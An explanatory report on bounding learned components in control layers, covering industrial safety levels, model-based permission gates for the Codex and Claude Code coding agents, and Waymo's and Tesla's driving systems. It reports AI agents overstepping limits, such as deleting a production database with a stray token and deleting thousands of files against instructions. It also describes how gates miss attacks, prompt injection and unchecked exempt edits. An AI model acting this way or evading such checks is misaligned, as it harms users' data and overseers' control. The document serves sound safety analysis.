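# Probabilistic components in control layers: where they are used in safety-relevant systems and how their behaviour is bounded

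## Control layers, switches and how reliability is counted

A control layer is the part of a system that permits, blocks, limits or selects actions, as distinct from the part that carries them out. Engineers have usually built control layers from fixed rules or hardware, or left the decision to a person. Some now use a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a neural network that reads camera images or a language model of the kind behind chatbots. Engineers often call such components probabilistic, though the word has several meanings. Where a wrong decision can injure someone or destroy property, they need to know how often the component will be wrong.

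Home voice assistants began moving from keyword matching to large language models in 2025, in a setting where mistakes affect little more than lights and coffee machines. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls the older Alexa and Google Assistant "template matchers". They listened for a keyword and then expected one to three more words, so after "play radio" they waited for the name of a station. Their successors, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, pass the request to a language model, which interprets the user's phrasing and then writes a command in the exact syntax the device accepts. The model can make an error at either step. Riedl was speaking to Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge. Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025) reproduces her December 2025 article.

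Tuohy found that the new assistants understood more than the old ones but were less reliable at simple tasks. A request to make the room dimmer and warmer adjusted both the lights and the thermostat. But turning on lights, setting timers and running routines (sequences of actions the user has set up in advance) had become inconsistent. Alexa+ repeatedly would not run Tuohy's coffee routine, and gave a different explanation almost every time. Tangermann, in *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, reports a similar complaint from the podcaster Kevin Roose, who could not cancel an alarm with a command that had worked perhaps a thousand times before.

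Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* is more positive and says smart-home control benefited most from the upgrade. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) relays one user's report that, after a year, simple requests took 3 to 5 seconds instead of 10 to 15 and the assistant managed the house better, though it still could not make coffee reliably. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) reports that tasks that worked under Google Assistant had become unreliable for some users. Some of these problems may be unrelated to language models. Keverenge's *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (2026) describes faults that look like ordinary software defects, such as alarm routines that open a settings page.

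None of these reviewers counted failures per thousand commands, so their accounts can suggest which assistants were more reliable but not by how much. The old assistants were also reliable at turning on the lights only if the user got the names right.

### What a control layer does

In this section, a switch is a control element with a fixed, specified response to each input. Template matchers, relays and allow-list rules are all switches. An assistant that uses a language model instead still selects actions, so it is still a control layer, but nobody has specified its response to each input. A language model could also replace a switch in systems where errors have more serious consequences.

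A pressure trip in a chemical plant shuts the process down only when the pressure passes a set point. It is separate from the equipment that runs the process and holds the pressure near its target. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training document from the 61508 Association, an industry group named after the safety standard IEC 61508, works through a typical design. Three transmitters measure the pressure, a logic unit acts if two of the three agree, and two valves close, either of which can stop the flow. The British safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes a trip from an interlock, which prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. An interlock releases by itself once the condition holds again, whereas a trip should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. Both perform a safety function, which means they bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a hazard arises.

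Pressing the emergency stop on a robot opens a circuit, so the motors lose power and the brakes hold the arm, whatever movement the robot's program was commanding. The switch's response is fixed, but a person has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

The software equivalent is a permission check. When a program tries to delete a file or send data to another machine, the check compares the request with a list of what that program may do. If the program is a software agent, which chooses its own next steps, engineers call the check a permission gate. A gate that works from a list will block a harmless command that isn't on the list and allow a listed command even when the context makes it destructive. These two errors are the main reason to put a language model in the gate, since it can use the context to decide whether to let a command run.

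### What "probabilistic" covers

In a language model, some of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Riedl blames this randomness for assistants that respond differently to the same command from one day to the next. A developer can switch the sampling off so that the software always chooses the most probable option.

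Even then, two runs may differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A large network performs billions of additions, and a server that processes many users' requests together may change their order as its load changes. This usually has no visible effect. But when two words are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. Engineers can remove this variation as well by fixing the order of the arithmetic, though this generally makes the model slower.

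The network that remains always gives the same output for the same input, but its behaviour on inputs outside its training examples is still unpredictable. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network makes few errors on those examples, and nobody specifies what it should do with other inputs. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, calls such models "not specification driven" and warns against trusting them on inputs not covered by their training data.

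Safety engineers worry about this unspecified response more than about sampling or rounding, because it undermines their usual way of verifying a system. To verify a pressure trip specified to act above, say, 10 bar, an engineer tests it a little below and a little above that pressure, and can reason about every pressure in between. No comparable rule exists for recognising a pedestrian from the brightness of a million pixels. Testing the network on one image reveals little about how it will respond to the next, because almost every image is far from every other in raw pixels. For the same reason, the committee finds it hard even to define what the training data cover. Engineers also have difficulty using existing methods to tell whether a new input resembles the training data, and they cannot yet identify gaps in the network's training by inspecting its parameters.

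The committee's example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It correctly labelled a photograph of a school bus, but labelled the same bus an ostrich after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to see. Repeatability does not prevent this kind of error. An engineer can measure the effect of sampling by running one input many times, but running a repeatable network many times on one photograph gives the same answer each time and no information about the altered photograph. Repeatability also means that anyone who finds an input that gets past such a network can confidently use it again.

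### Error rates and failure on demand

A check that sorts actions into dangerous and harmless has two error rates. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The number of mistakes also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the check has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocks nine of the dangerous actions and misses one. It also blocks about ten of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly half of the actions it blocks are harmless despite the low false-positive rate.

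Improving one of the two rates usually worsens the other. A learned check typically produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold at which it blocks an action. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones.

Plant engineers count the same two kinds of error under other names. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, use the example of a shutdown valve. It is a dangerous failure if the valve fails to close, and a safe failure if it closes when nothing is wrong, which can interrupt production but does not compromise safety. The closest equivalent of the miss rate is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function does not act when it is needed.

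An engineer can estimate this probability for a single valve with a short calculation. The 61508 Association uses data with a rate of 2.1 per million hours for dangerous failures that automatic diagnosis misses. Staff test the valve once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure can occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for about half the interval, or 4,380 hours. The expected share of time that the valve is out of action without anyone knowing is therefore 0.0000021 × 4,380, or about 0.009. If a demand arrives at a random moment, there is roughly a 1 in 110 chance that the valve will not work.

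With two valves, the figure improves to about 1 in 950. It would improve much more if the valves failed independently, but the calculation assumes that one dangerous failure in ten has a cause that disables both at once. This assumption accounts for about nine-tenths of the calculated failure probability. For the whole trip, including its transmitters and logic, the calculation gives 1.3 failures per 1,000 demands. This rises to 3.4 per 1,000 for the same hardware if the yearly test reveals only 85% of hidden valve faults and similar corrections are made for the other parts.

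IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of required reliability for safety functions. The Association lists the bands for functions that a plant rarely uses, and a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics adds those for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
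|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pressure trip falls in SIL 2 under either set of assumptions, which makes it more reliable than a plant operator. Where a safety function depends on an operator taking the right action, HSE assumes a failure in 1 of 10 demands for a well-designed system, and allows 1 in 100 at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. The reliability required of a learned component is therefore much lower if it replaces a person than if it replaces a relay.

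The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5%, which counts as excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can achieve. The comparison is rough because the 5% is a rate per image, while the 10⁻⁹ that HSE gives as the lowest claimable figure is a rate per hour. Many misread images do no harm, especially if the camera takes another a moment later, but a camera may supply thousands of images an hour. The gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units, though its true size is hard to judge from these two figures.

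### Random failures and systematic faults

The valve calculation works because hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure. IEC 61508, as quoted in Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), defines a random hardware failure as one that results from degradation and occurs at an unpredictable moment. Every other failure is systematic, which means that it follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Examples include a programming error, a valve installed the wrong way round, and a gas detector with its protective cover left on.

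According to the standard, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures. It therefore requires a calculation like the one above for hardware. For software, it prescribes methods of specification, design and testing that become stricter as the SIL rises, and engineers do not calculate the probability that a program contains a fatal mistake.

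A repeatable network that misreads an image has failed systematically by this definition, because the same image will produce the same error until someone retrains or redesigns the network. People still quote error rates for networks, and an argument from Lundteigen and Rausand justifies this. A systematic fault causes a failure only when some condition triggers it, so if that condition occurs at random, the failures can be treated as random too. The resulting rate then describes the component and its surroundings together. A seized valve stays open whatever caused the pressure to rise, but a network fails on some demands and not on others. A rate measured on one mix of situations may therefore be badly off for another, and it becomes misleading once somebody starts looking for inputs that the network gets wrong.

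With that caution, the rates can be compared. Suppose a plant needs a trip ten times a year and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. That leaves 0.01 unprotected demands a year, or one a century. If the trip were replaced by a check that misses 17% of dangerous cases, as one permission gate for coding agents does, there would be 1.7 unprotected demands a year, or one about every seven months. A 17% miss rate is too high even for the SIL 1 band, and it is worse than the figure HSE assumes for a typical operator.

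The bands for failure on demand do not strictly apply to this trip, because HSE counts anything that acts more than once a year as high-demand and rates it in failures per hour. At one demand a year the bands do apply, and the same two rates give one unprotected demand every 1,000 years and one about every six years. Whether one every six years is tolerable depends on the consequence, which might be a coding agent deleting a folder that has a backup or a pressure vessel bursting.

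Engineers have responded to learned components in four main ways. Some would keep them out of safety functions, as certain safety standards already require. Others let a learned component act but set fixed limits on it, so that a simpler mechanism takes over before the system leaves the states in which it can stay safe. Researchers in formal verification try to prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a given range. Others, often companies with large fleets or many users, would judge a component by how often it has failed in service, regardless of how it works internally.

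## Coding agents whose permissions are decided by a model

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as editing a file or running a command in the shell, the text interface developers use to operate a computer. The program returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Unless restricted, these commands run with the developer's access, which may include a company's live databases. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each put a language model in the permission gate, the step that decides whether a proposed action may run, of their coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which are two of the best known.

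### Prompts, allow rules and sandboxes

Before models decided permissions, users did, with the help of fixed rules. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could add allow rules that let commands beginning with certain words run without approval. Codex relied more on a sandbox, an enforced limit on what a command can access. In its default mode, the agent could read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands without network access, and it needed the user's approval for anything else. Both products also had a setting that turned off approvals entirely.

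Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading closely. The high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests, which may be a sign that they read the individual requests less closely.

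Another problem was that many allow rules were very broad. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to a model's judgement was almost no checking.

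### Codex: a reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It sends Codex's approval requests to a second agent, the reviewer, instead of a person. The first agent still works inside a sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions. It has to request approval when a command needs something outside the sandbox, such as a network connection or a file in another folder.

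The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript of the session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent to find a materially safer route or ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

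*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

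The team used synthetic cases to estimate that kind of error, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary traffic. They report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user would accept. It was 99.3% for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to hijack the agent. The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. The team says that most of those misses were actions the reviewer classified as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed.

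The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which implies a false-positive rate of just under 1% if the users were right to approve them.

Trębacz and colleagues write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. Unlike an allow rule, the reviewer can base its decisions on what the user asked for and how much damage an action would cause, but nobody has specified those decisions in advance. OpenAI's documentation states that Auto-review is not a deterministic security guarantee.

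### Claude Code: three tiers and two stages

Anthropic's auto mode, which came out shortly before Auto-review, doesn't depend on a sandbox, although users can combine it with one. It sorts actions into three tiers. In the first, Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and anything the user's own rules permit. In the second, it allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review them in version control, which records successive versions of the code. In the third, it sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier.

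The classifier is another Claude model. Its prompt contains plain-language rules about what to block, what to allow as an exception and how to tell whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic initially supplied more than twenty block rules, including ones against mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off logging.

In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass, and Claude Code runs them immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and this second answer is final. Using two stages saves money because the model writes out its reasoning only for the few flagged actions.

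The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the output of commands and the contents of files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. (A separate check scans this material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.)

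Because so much is removed, the classifier lacks facts that might decide the case. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the name in a real list or made it up. Codex's reviewer could, because it receives relevant output. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the output, performance on overeager actions got worse, perhaps because the transcripts were longer and included the agent's own framing. Removing the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the output produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

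When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. Each attempt is another chance for something dangerous to get through, so after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Unattended runs, which have no user to ask, originally ended at this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

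### Error rates and consent

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions, and compared the first stage alone with the complete two-stage system.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

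The second stage checks only the actions flagged by the first, so it can release those but can't catch dangerous ones that the first stage missed. Going by these rates, it released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged dangerous ones. Harmless actions are far more common, and without the second stage about one in twelve of them would be blocked, which would make long tasks tedious.

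The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is about nine misses out of 52. The true rate could be quite different because the set is small. Each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. The 17% is also higher than the miss rate on synthetic cases, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's 90.3%, though the two companies tested different kinds of action.

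In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes awaiting review), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server and can destroy other people's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

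These errors are hard to avoid because people rarely spell out everything they consent to. Requiring explicit permission for every step would reduce misses but bring back the constant prompts that auto mode was supposed to remove. Anthropic considers the 17% a substantial improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who had carefully reviewed every action.

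On August 7, 2026 Anthropic nevertheless announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, citing among other evidence a study in which it caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that study and asked for more independent confirmation. On October 22 Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. In current versions of Claude Code it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, though organisations can turn it off. Anthropic still advises people to personally review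 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

OpenAI's testers misled its Auto-review into approving commands. The safety company Apollo Research also got attacks past Anthropic's auto mode, which still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

### The rules that remain fixed

Much of auto mode is ordinary program code. Claude Code first compares each action with the user's own rules, which can deny it, allow it or require a prompt. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Claude Code then applies the exemptions for reading and for edits in the project folder before it consults the classifier. The limits of three and 20 blocks are also fixed, and Claude Code always denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict.

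These rules match only the text of a command, so they can mishandle variants that their author didn't anticipate. For example, a developer can require a prompt for every command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic warns that this rule won't catch the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words. A narrow allow rule can also let a destructive variant of a familiar command run without going to the classifier. Users can close this second gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

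The "hard deny" categories are instructions to the classifier rather than fixed rules. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they should not go. Neither the user's consent nor an allow exception is supposed to clear a hard deny, so the classifier does not have to judge whether the user's consent covers the action, which caused most of the misses on overeager actions. But it still has to recognise that a particular command is exfiltration, and the version Anthropic first tested missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule in the permission settings, which blocks a matching command before it reaches the classifier.

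A prohibition that the user types into the conversation is even less dependable. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block and rereads the message at every check. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction.

In Codex, the sandbox is the main fixed part. The reviewer can approve a particular action outside it but can't change the sandbox's boundaries. Destructive actions that the sandbox already permits, such as deleting a file in the agent's working folder, never reach the reviewer.

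### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Anthropic's figures come from its own employees' sessions and synthetic cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that are easy to misread. They chose four maintenance tasks: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. They wrote 128 prompts for these tasks, varying how explicit the request was, how many objects it might cover and how much was at stake. A vague prompt might be "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

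The simulated systems also contained similar objects that the agent was not supposed to touch, such as other people's jobs with nearly identical names. A fixed rule determined in advance which objects each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another Claude model judged each against the objects its request covered. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

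| Actions | Dangerous | Let through | Harmless | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 93 file edits, or 36.8% of all actions, never reached the classifier. The simulated systems kept their records, such as a list of running jobs, in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list instead. The edit was the easiest way to do the task, and nothing indicates that the agent was trying to evade the gate. Of these edits, 51 were dangerous. Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped them, for an overall miss rate of 36%.

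The risk of exempting edits in a project folder depends on what the folder contains. Edits to ordinary source code do little harm until somebody runs the code, and version control can usually restore the old version. The exemption is riskier where files directly control live systems, as they may in configuration management and data pipelines. It still applies, except to certain protected paths.

The classifier also performed badly on the actions it did receive. Many dangerous actions looked just like legitimate ones and were dangerous because the job or branch belonged to somebody else. Ji and colleagues point out that checking ownership would require information about the system, which the classifier by design doesn't get. The classifier seemed to respond to the scale of an action instead. It missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request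 was broadest, although part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from very different test sets, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's cases were mistakes that somebody had noticed in real work, so the set excludes any subtle enough to escape notice. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which makes their cases harder than a typical day's work. They also used simulated tools, a single run per prompt and a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since changed. A company can't infer the miss rate on its own systems from either figure. The stress test does show that the miss rate rises steeply when the transcript lacks the relevant facts.

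The gate also made little difference to how the tasks turned out. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no gate and 42 with auto mode. Results improved most on tasks that involved restarting services and got slightly worse on those that involved cleaning up stored files.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study the same group published in July, measured how often agents overstep when nothing checks them. It tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 prompts, ranging from precise to very vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Agents were barely less likely to act when given hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system. With vague instructions, a gate would therefore face dangerous actions regularly, and one with a high miss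 rate would soon let some through.

### Effects that a command does not show

Even a complete transcript sometimes doesn't show whether a command is safe. Developers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. It removes temporary files in one project, but the source code and its entire history in the other. A gate that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

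Caper first runs a command in an isolated copy of the project without network access. A language model then receives a summary of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and the secrets it read, and decides whether these actions fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state. On a set of tasks with harmful code hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

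Wu and colleagues built this set around the problem that Caper addresses. On a broader benchmark by another team, the gap was smaller: harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. One of the six systems was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product directly. Caper also works only for effects that the computer can undo, which excludes deletions on another company's server.

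In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The sequence took about nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. The token had broad permissions, Railway's API asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

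Anthropic lists searching for stray credentials among the actions auto mode should block. But the PocketOS agent was running in another company's product, so the incident is not evidence of how well auto mode blocks such searches.

A less well-documented case involves Claude Code itself. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer who had told the agent to leave the original files alone and work on copies. While clearing out a test folder, the agent followed links that pointed back to the originals and deleted 48,218 of them in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the version control history that might have been used to restore them. If the account is accurate, the command may have looked like routine tidying to anyone who didn't know about the links.

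PocketOS got its data back. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour waiting period, but the agent had used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface, so it now applies to every deletion, whether requested by a person, a script or an agent.

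## Learned models that steer vehicles, robots and industrial plants

Physical machines can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a collision or a chemical release, whereas data deleted by a coding agent can sometimes be recovered. The learned model's usual role also differs. In Codex and Claude Code, a language model took over deciding which actions to permit. In vehicles, robots and plants, the model more often selects the movement or setting, and something else checks or limits that choice before a motor or valve responds.

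### From separate driving modules to one network

The software of a self-driving car used to consist of separate parts. Perception code turned sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction code estimated where each object would go, planning code chose a path, and control code converted the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Some parts, especially perception, contained neural networks, but programmers wrote most of the planning rules. Engineers could read what one part passed to the next, so if the car didn't stop for a cyclist, they could check whether the cyclist was on the list.

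Waymo once used one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has since moved to fewer, larger models. The company writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the many specialised modules became impossible to maintain at scale.

A different weakness of planning rules is that programmers must put a value on each trade-off. A driver may steer around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, but a programmer would have to specify how large a puddle justifies how much risk, and do the same for thousands of other trade-offs. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave this example in a post described in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He said in a talk quoted in Understanding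 AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands.

Training explains much of the difference. To train a network to imitate good drivers, a computer compares the network's output with what a person did, works out how each numerical parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. In a modular system, this correction stops at the boundary between one part and the next, whereas in an end-to-end network it runs from the driving output back to the layers that process the camera pixels. Those layers can then learn to detect anything that helps with driving, such as signs that an animal is about to cross, even if no engineer thought to list it.

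But a network trained only in this way produces no list of objects for engineers to read after a failure. If the network outputs a path, which is a series of positions over the next few seconds, another program can compare it with the positions of nearby objects before the car follows it. If the network outputs a steering angle instead, the checking program must first calculate where that angle would take the car.

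### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that is learned at every stage, from sensor input to proposed path. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to support fast reactions. A vision-language model, which relates images to words, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. It is too slow to control the car directly, so it only adds hints. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths.

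Waymo can train these components together, passing corrections through all of them, which is the main feature of end-to-end systems. Unlike those systems, Waymo's network must also produce a readable description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. Onboard software can use this description to check a proposed path. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and gives them a matching structure to make this training more effective.

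A separate validation layer examines every path before the car follows it. According to Waymo, the layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, so it does not work entirely like a fixed interlock. A limit on braking force can be a fixed number, but collision risk depends partly on what a pedestrian will do next, which no fixed rule can predict.

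Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but also says that the network that generates the paths generates signals for validating them. If the planner and the validator rely on the same description of the scene, both would miss a pedestrian absent from it. This would be a common-cause failure (one cause that defeats several checks at once). Neither of Waymo's posts explains which inputs the layer shares with the driving model or gives a miss rate for the layer.

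Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Outsiders don't have the test results. Waymo also has a commercial reason to argue for validation layers, lidar and detailed maps, because, as Axios points out, standards built around them would favour the company with the longest head start. However, Waymo's cars already carry paying passengers in several cities and have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

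### Tesla's driver, and cars without one

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. In 2026 Tesla sought European approval for it under a provision for new technologies that existing rules don't fit. *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla submitted, states that a neural network produces the car's path through "continuous probabilistic optimization", which makes it incompatible with deterministic, rule-based regulations. Kurek's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* describes the company's models for cars and humanoid robots as taking in pixels and producing actuation commands.

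Tesla requested exemptions from some fixed limits so that its software could adjust to the circumstances instead. UN Regulation 171, which governs systems of this type, limits how hard a car may corner, and Tesla asked for permission to exceed that limit. It also asked to let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit that the car has detected. A limiter tied to the road sign would respond the same way on an empty road as in fast traffic. In support of its request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. At high speeds, FSD was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of cases. This is evidence that FSD keeps pace with other drivers, though a regulator might reasonably object that those drivers were speeding too.

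The main safeguard in Tesla's submission is the driver. The car monitors the driver with a camera, gives increasingly urgent warnings if the driver stops paying attention, and slows to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. Tesla argues that an assessment of FSD should cover more than how well it carries out manoeuvres, because its safety also depends on this monitoring, on limits that vary with the context and on driver training. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested the system for more than a year and a half before issuing a type approval that is provisionally valid in the Netherlands. It classifies FSD as driver assistance and holds the driver responsible at all times.

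Automatic emergency braking evidently also stays on while FSD is driving, since Tesla reports how often it activates then. The braking itself is simple, but triggering it is harder because the car must first recognise an obstacle from its sensors. Emergency braking in a camera-based car may therefore miss an obstacle for the same reason that the driving network did.

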